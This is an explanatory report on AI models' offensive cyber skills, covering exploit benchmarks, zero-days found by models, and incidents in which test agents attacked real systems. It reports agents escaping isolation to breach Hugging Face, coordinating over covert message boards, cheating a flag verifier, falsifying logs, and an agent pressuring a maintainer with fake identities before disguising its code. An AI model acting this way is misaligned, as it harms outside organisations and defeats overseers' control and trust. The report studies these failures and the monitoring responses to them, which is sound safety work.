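GPT-5.5 triggered nearly three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but never ran its own code in the standard harness. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, it did so for one flaw. A benchmark that stopped at crashes would have shown a moderate difference between the two models and missed the much larger one. (Anthropic's researchers put Mythos Preview's total at 21 flaws instead of 18. Lee and Brumley ran Anthropic's models five times per flaw but counted only three runs, to match the other companies'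 models, and the extra runs could account for the difference.)

Lee and Brumley think that the publicly available models lacked the skill to finish, and that more turns wouldn't have helped much. The models' failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, and Mythos Preview usually completed its successful exploits between turns 110 and 200. This is fairly good evidence. Their argument that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before is weaker, because Mythos Preview reached successive levels at around turns 40, 60 and 110 to 200, a much smaller increase.

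The publicly available models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser. The relevant code there is short and self-contained. The models made almost no progress on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, which require reasoning about several rounds of optimisation at once. Mythos Preview succeeded on both types. In one case it used a method that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

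Even a perfect score on ExploitBench wouldn't amount to an attack on someone's browser. The benchmark runs one fixed version of V8 by itself in a small test program. Lee and Brumley don't test whether an exploit escapes detection, keeps its access afterwards, or works when the attacker is unsure of the version.

GPT-6 Astra's 100% on the public benchmark may partly reflect memory, so OpenAI's additional test on newer flaws is a useful check. ThaiCERT, a Thai computer-security agency, reports success rates of nearly 40% for Astra and about 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be this newer test. Astra's drop from 100% may also reflect stricter scoring, since the new test seems to count only successful code execution, while the old score may also give credit for earlier stages. Astra still outperforms its predecessor on the newer flaws, which is harder to explain by memory.

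### Attacking current products

Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closest to testing whether a model can break real software. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with nothing planted. Each challenge gives the model an objective that a tester can verify. Depending on the challenge, the model may need to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

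GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions weren't very good. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Real products don't come with a known solution, so it is difficult to predict how hard they will be to break. Some challenges may have no solution at all.

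The zero at the Elite level is also based on few challenges. Sol solved 34 challenges in total and no more than about 17% of any group, so the three lower groups must contain at least about 195 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 30 challenges would solve none of them about a fifth of the time.

While attempting the challenges, Astra discovered and exploited several zero-days that Sol had not found. Irregular describes three of its findings in general terms and says that it is reporting all the new flaws to those responsible:

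- A memory error in a widely used open-source database let an attacker with network access run commands with the powers of the database server. The latest release at the time of testing was among the affected versions.
- A memory error in the JavaScript engine of a common browser let the model run its own code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's outer sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it.
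- A flaw on an up-to-date mobile device let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

The database flaw is probably the most serious of the three, because an attacker who exploits it needs no further step to control the server process. Exploiting the text-message flaw requires a malicious app that already has access to the messages.

OpenAI's own tests turned up two more zero-days. ThaiCERT says that one was part of an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the victim's machine, while the other gave an ordinary user's account full control of an operating system. If that summary is accurate, Astra got past a browser sandbox, the obstacle that Irregular removed from its browser test, though on a different target.

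These discoveries are stronger evidence of real-world skill than any score on already known flaws, because recall can't explain them. But Irregular ran the evaluation with OpenAI and compared only OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't yet check the undisclosed flaws or rerun the challenges.

Irregular concludes that the capabilities it saw did not extend to "fully hardened targets", but AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network combined many ordinary products with strong settings, which gives an attacker more places to look for a mistake than a single well-protected product does.

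Evasion scores hardly changed between the two models. On the evasion tasks in Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 narrow tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Nobody was responding to alarms in Zero Energy, so a weakness in evasion couldn't have shown up there. Against a company with a working security team, evasion might matter more than the skills that improved.

### Did the simpler tests predict these results?

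Irregular's narrow tasks are the nearest thing in its evaluation to CTF challenges, and they allow a comparison of the same two models at several levels of realism:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | No runs solved | All completed runs solved |

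The narrow tasks, which were already nearly saturated, ranked the models correctly but showed little about how far apart they were. Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks, yet it failed every run on Zero Energy.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show a similar pattern. They were almost level on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three, a difference that may be luck. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview led by 18 flaws to none. The gap was much smaller on *ExploitGym*, the larger exploit benchmark, where Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitGym turns off protections by default, including V8's sandbox, where GPT-5.5 usually got stuck. Leaving out one realistic defence can therefore make two quite different models look similar.

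Narrow tasks also sometimes rank models in a different order than cyber ranges do. AISI found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on its narrow suite but did worse on the range The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for security even when it came out. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The evidence from so few ranges is thin, but it fits the idea that long attacks require some ability to keep a plan coherent that short tasks don't measure.

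No model that scored poorly on narrow tasks did well in the realistic tests, so low scores seem to predict failure fairly well, though high scores don't reliably predict success.

More realistic tests can mislead in the same way once a model scores near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy is likewise weak evidence of how it would do on a network with a security team.

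## What can go wrong during training and testing?

AISI switched off safeguards when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy. Evaluators commonly do this because they can't measure a model's ability on a task it refuses to attempt. Developers who train models on security tasks have a similar reason, since a refusal earns no reward. In both cases the agent gets credit for breaking into systems and runs without the filters that would normally stop it. If it can reach systems outside its environment, it may attack real targets. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all discovered that their agents had done so.

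If the reward depends only on getting the flag, cheating is the only thing a model can learn from a task with no honest solution. The model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt fails, but if one attempt gets the flag by cheating, training makes the model more likely to try something similar.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

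The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to the technical report OpenAI published alongside that account. They also took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data.

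OpenAI had intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

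OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the vast majority never used the message board. With that many agents, even very unlikely behaviour is likely to happen at least once. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would find one would be about 86%. The message board then let other agents use what that agent had found.

The attack followed two months of warning signs:

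| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared service, and OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator access to it |
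| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect its agents to the breach |

Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this. The staff who investigated the June alert had linked it to an improvised message board, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI was also partly lucky to get the alert on 19 July, because it was triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face.

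### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

Models had solved the other 700 tasks, 78% of the total, at least once. That is more than the 60 to 70% that the benchmark's creators consider exploitable in the intended way. This may be because OpenAI's verifier checked only for the flag, so an agent could get credit for using a different flaw or for cheating.

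The agents didn't know that they could score by submitting the flags alone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read ExploitGym's published description, which says the agent must also use the intended flaw, and they assumed OpenAI would check. So they spent days looking for ways to make their solutions appear legitimate, and many continued to attack Hugging Face long after they had the right answer.

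METR believes the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their attempts to second-guess the verifier. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags. If it's right, a stricter verifier won't necessarily stop cheating, since believing there was a second check was enough to give these agents another target.

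METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

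The two organisations also seem to disagree about whether agents managed to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where the command shown was not the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its verifiers and monitors. The two organisations may be describing different records, but the question matters because OpenAI's new controls depend on those logs.

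Not all of the agents went along with the attack. Some wrote that it was clearly unethical and left the board. Another paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

### Did training encourage this?

OpenAI found that similar behaviour had earned rewards during reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator powers on the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

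Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. The model had also trained while the first message board was open, so it may have learned there that other agents could help.

This evidence supports OpenAI's view that training contributed, but the company hasn't reported training a comparable model without these rewards. Its examples are ordinary office, science and programming tasks, so removing security challenges from training might leave much of the habit in place, although a model with less hacking skill could do less damage with it.

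Anthropic got a different result when it looked for the origins of a related problem, its models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. The problem appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause.

### AISI's incident

AISI had its own incident within weeks, described in its *Incident Report*. To compare two cyber ranges, it ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

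In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left public messages offering to work with other agents. Some of those other agents later found and used the accounts left for them.

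AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and one run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. These rates are rough at best, because some agents reused earlier agents' accounts and so weren't acting independently.

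The agents didn't have to break out of anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It also hadn't told them to leave real people alone. AISI had published its findings on cheating a few days earlier, on 21 July, and it now says it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI thinks this probably encouraged more extreme approaches, but it can't be the full explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

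### Faulty environments and faulty behaviour

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during CTF exercises because an outside partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

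| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Limits on the task | Exploit an assigned program, working alone | No explicit ban on targeting real people | Told there was no internet, but not which systems were in scope |
| Problem with the task | Many tasks probably impossible | Faulty prompts in some runs | Real systems within reach of a fictional exercise |
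| How it came to light | Hugging Face's disclosure and an internal security alert | Security alert during the runs | Later search of old transcripts |

A misconfigured environment explains how an agent reached a real system, but not why the agent attacked it. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behavior recklessness combined with biased reasoning.

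Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented much of the harm in this case, but probably not in the Mythos 5 case.

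OpenAI's incident is the clearest example of agents ignoring limits. Its agents got around technical barriers, and some wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task before attacking it. They were pursuing a score, as were many of the agents that cheated in less dramatic ways in earlier tests. Anthropic and AISI also report that their agents were still trying to complete the assigned exercise. None of the three accounts describes an agent that set out to cause harm for its own sake.

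### Pauses and new controls

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. In the meantime it ran smaller experiments to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended.

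OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. This estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

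Anthropic's tests showed that its new monitors of this type would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

OpenAI also found that its normal product instructions and harness can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. But if 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, so isolation remains necessary. OpenAI is building more tightly separated sandboxes.

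OpenAI plans to reward models during training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. This would correct the incentive that impossible tasks create, but the verifier has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. If it also rewards a model for giving up on a hard task that has a solution, the model will learn to quit too early. The distinction is difficult to make for the 198 unsolved tasks, since nobody can be sure that all of them are impossible.

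AISI is adding live monitoring, finer controls on network access and checks that each task has a solution within its scope. Its evaluators must now justify any internet access. On 1 October AISI reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A follow-up on 23 October examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. By then AISI was describing the incident as a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as well as of test design.

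AISI has also worked since 2024 on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. A safety case for training on security tasks would have to show that even a skilled agent trying to escape the environment could not do so. It would also need evidence of how the model behaves if containment fails. That evidence is hard to get, because Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

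Newer models don't consistently behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

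## Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The agents of July 2026 attacked real organisations without being asked to. People can also use the same skill to attack a target on purpose, or to repair software before an attacker exploits its flaws. A company that writes a program, as Mozilla writes the Firefox browser, is much better placed to benefit from such repairs than a hospital that runs hundreds of programs written by others.

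### Advantages on each side

The maker of a program has its source code, can test a new version before release, and can fix a flaw for every user with one patch. These advantages help only if the maker looks for flaws, has staff to write patches, and has users who install them. Some old software no longer has a maintainer. With open-source programs, attackers can read the code too.

Attackers need only one way in, and a failed attempt does them little harm. Suppose a criminal working by hand attacks five companies a month and breaks into one. A less skilled agent that succeeds against only 1% of its targets would break into ten if it attacked 1,000 companies a month. Defenders can't accept such a high failure rate. Even if only 1% of a defensive agent's 1,000 changes to a live network break something, the company has ten outages.

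Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's NCSC, made a similar argument in September 2026, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He points out that an attacker gets a clear sign of success, because the exploit works or the malware reports back. Defensive work often has no such sign, and it takes place on the systems the defender is trying to protect, so a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access as thoroughly as an attack would. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

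A flag is useful in training because it provides the sign of success he describes. But his argument is much stronger for running a network than for repairing software. Someone searching source code for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker, since a test input either crashes the program or doesn't, and can try a patch on a copy first. No equivalent test shows that a network is free of intruders, because careful intruders may go unnoticed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should therefore help software makers find bugs about as much as it helps attackers, and help people defending live networks less.

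### Short run and long run

A common official view is that attackers will gain before defenders do. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which summarises NCSC guidance for organisations in Northern Ireland, says AI makes attacks easier and faster in the near term but has strong potential to improve defences in future.

A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and the maker search it independently, each side finds a share *p* of the flaws, and the maker fixes everything it finds. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is then

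100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Still unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its maker and attackers each have the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the maker misses. If an AI system raises both sides' chance from 10% to 50%, attackers gain, because the expected number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25. A further rise to 99% helps the maker by cutting that number to about 1. But attackers need only one flaw, and even at 99% they have about a 63% chance of holding at least one they can use.

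The calculation also leaves out a lot. Developers keep adding new code with new flaws, so the search for flaws never ends. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. And a developer's fixes protect only the users who install them.

Not all officials agree that attackers are currently ahead. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, discusses how organisations can "retain a defender advantage", which implies that they already have one. It lists three uses of AI for defence: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, also sees a chance for defenders to get ahead and says that attackers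 "aren't omnipotent". In June 2024, FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* reported that US officials believed AI gave defenders a decided advantage. The models of that time could do little hacking without help, so this view is weak evidence about current ones.

Chismon is more doubtful about relying on the long run. He expects automated defence to take time, effort and research and, as Martin reports, warns organisations not to wait for it. The long-run argument also applies mainly to software flaws. Many intruders get in with a leaked password or through a badly configured server, and no software maker can fix those once for everyone.

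### The patching gap

A repair protects nobody until it is installed, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. For an open-source program, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A developer adds the repair to the public source code.
2. The maker tests the new version and releases an update.
3. Users install the update, some within hours and others after months.

Once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old code with the new. If the only change is a check that rejects overlong input, for example, the attacker learns where the flaw is and roughly what triggers it. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 18 of 41 patches.

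The patching gap, or patch gap, is the time between a fix's public release and its installation. In a May 2025 press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the NCSC said that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

When attackers build exploits faster, more users are still exposed. Suppose the share of users who haven't installed a security update halves every three days. If building an exploit takes 14 days, about 4% of users are still exposed when it is ready. If it takes one day, about 79% are. To reduce that share to 4% within one day, users would have to install updates about 14 times as fast.

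An experiment with Firefox suggests that this is already a practical problem. Thomas's *Firefox*, a French article on Mozilla's plans, reports that researchers at Epoch AI asked GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to build attacks on Firefox using the information available when each version came out. The attacks compromised six versions in the laboratory by combining several flaws. At least one flaw was previously unknown, so the model wasn't only reading patches. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October 2026. The six successes show that such attacks are possible, but not how often an attempt would work.

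Two days later, Mozilla explained how it plans to reduce the risk. An attacker who wants to take over a computer through Firefox usually needs one flaw to control the process that displays a web page and another to escape the sandbox around it. Mozilla plans to spread out some fixes so that hints about both kinds of flaw are less often public at the same time. It already keeps some tests confidential until users have the update, because a test that checks whether a flaw is fixed can also reveal how to trigger it.

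If Mozilla spreads out its repairs and holds one back for two weeks, anyone who has found the same flaw independently can use it for two weeks longer. The delay is worthwhile only if attackers are more likely to learn of the flaw from the patch than to discover it themselves, and better models make both more likely.

### How many flaws have defenders fixed?

Firefox provides the clearest figures on how defenders have gained. Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April* gives the same total and puts the earlier rate at about two dozen a month. Mozilla credits AI, mainly Mythos Preview, with finding 271 of the 423. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that a user could be attacked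 just by visiting a malicious page.

The other 152 fixes are still seven times the 2025 monthly average, so AI may have contributed to some of them too, or the staff may have been searching harder. The increase also began before April. Security Boulevard reports that the April total was about five times the March total, which would make March roughly four times the 2025 average.

These figures count repairs, which matter more than the number of suspected flaws, but they are still a poor measure of how safe Firefox is. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against judging security by the number of published flaws, since companies don't have to publish the ones they find themselves. Mozilla has also changed how it counts memory errors found by its staff, and now lists each one separately instead of grouping them under one entry.

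That makes the later numbers hard to compare with April's. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, and Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports that Mozilla knew of no attacks using them. Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the flaws, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. OpenAI's total includes 34 credited to Codex Security, its bug-finding agent. AI probably helped find more than those 41, because Mozilla's own team also uses the strongest models. Since September, Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks, so fixes reach users sooner.

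A better measure would estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for bugs if two teams search independently:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, the estimated total is 200, and about 50 remain undiscovered. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 2,000. Teams with similar models would probably find more of the same flaws than independent teams would, which would make the software look safer than it is.

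DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, tested repair as well as discovery. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Patching fell somewhat behind discovery, even in a contest designed around repair. The models available then were much weaker than those of late 2026.

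The UK government has also started searching its own code. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a pilot, Project DROMOS, in which the strongest AI models found hundreds of potential issues. Until someone confirms and fixes them, these are much weaker evidence of a defensive gain than Mozilla's repairs.

### What the findings cost maintainers

Every reported flaw needs triage, which means working out whether it is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that until a few months earlier, most AI-generated reports to open-source projects were unwanted "slop". Anyone could cheaply prompt a model to find a supposed problem, but maintainers had to spend time and money refuting it.

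If 5 of every 100 reports are real and each takes two hours to check, maintainers spend 40 hours checking reports for every real flaw they find. If each report must include a test input that triggers the problem, a computer can reject most of the other 95. A quick, reliable check makes the work practical, as it does in training. Mythos Preview can build such test inputs, and Mozilla attributes its results both to better models and to better ways of steering them and filtering out noise, as Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* reports.

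Mozilla still described "a lot of work and long days" for its team. If each of April's 423 repairs took half a working day, they would have occupied about ten engineers for the month. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings couldn't keep up with even a fraction of that work, though thousands of programs may depend on the library. Attackers don't have this workload because they can ignore every finding except the one they use.

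### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic, the only source for this figure, estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces others would need to check it. Anthropic also said the attackers' method had a weakness, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details.

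On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) that a developer had published in July. ARTEX is essentially a harness for several agents, and the user connects it to an outside model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI said attackers had used ARTEX against many industries since at least August. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

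The attackers mostly used cheap models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Models much weaker than the best are evidently good enough for some real attacks, so testing the strongest model doesn't show when criminals will begin to benefit. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

News reports differ on what one of the FBI's largest figures counts. Some say an attack involving the software company ConnectWise gave intruders access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The FBI's statement, as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication". IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* likewise says the figure counts attempted access, not confirmed breaches.

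Amazon recorded AI agents directly by running decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. The agents were looking for login keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used stolen keys to run more searches. Amazon couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems, and Claude exaggerated its successes in the earlier campaign, so agents' own records aren't good proof of a break-in. News reports disagree about what Amazon concluded with moderate confidence. IBTimes UK says Amazon concluded that ARTEX was involved, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says it concluded that several groups linked to China were responsible.

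Official statements in the UK changed over the autumn. On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

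The size of the rise would be easier to judge with before-and-after counts, but the NCSC's latest annual figures (1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant) cover the year to 31 August, which ended just before the rise began. Investigators also look harder for signs of AI once they expect to find them, which could account for part of the rise.

AI is suspected, but not proven, to have enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays UK pensions and benefits. The department detected the incident on 26 November and took several services offline. It later confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access, but said there was no evidence that personal details had been compromised, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told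 a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government hasn't publicly identified the tools, and cautions against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding.

| Case | Basis for saying attackers used AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's records of its own model | How much of the work the model did |
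| South Korean financial institutions | FBI alert | How closely people directed the agents |
| ConnectWise customers | FBI alert | How many of the 2,250 attempts succeeded |
| Theft of AI keys | Activity on Amazon's decoy systems | Whether the successes claimed elsewhere were real |
| DWP | The Prime Minister's statement | Whether AI was involved at all |

Most of these cases involve familiar weaknesses, but Expert Insights mentions that Google disrupted a campaign using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. So attackers have probably begun to use AI for the harder work that ExploitBench measures, though default passwords and careless settings are still easier to exploit.

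### How much does AI help a human attacker?

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. To measure it, researchers could randomly divide 200 beginners into two groups, let only one group use the AI system, and give everyone the same practice network. If 10% succeed without AI and 25% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined.

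Reports of real attacks can't provide this comparison, since nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without the tool. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, then a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, made a milder claim in 2024. She said at the event FedScoop covered that AI could bring a beginner up to an intermediate level. Both claims are plausible, but they are officials' judgments about the attackers they see, not the results of trials.

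The NCSC's statement that such tools add no new ability is consistent with the FBI's, because the NCSC's is about the typical attacker and the FBI's is about the least skilled. A tool that adds nothing to an experienced criminal's abilities can still let a beginner do the same things.

Tests of autonomous agents provide indirect evidence of how much AI helps human attackers. Help Net Security notes that AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure this help. But if an agent can complete an attack alone, a beginner who can start the agent and choose a target can in principle achieve about as much. The agent's own success rate is then a rough minimum for the pair's. This reasoning applies only if the beginner can get a version without safeguards and doesn't interfere with it. Measuring what experts gain by working alongside an agent would still require trials with people.

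### The NCSC's assessment and advice

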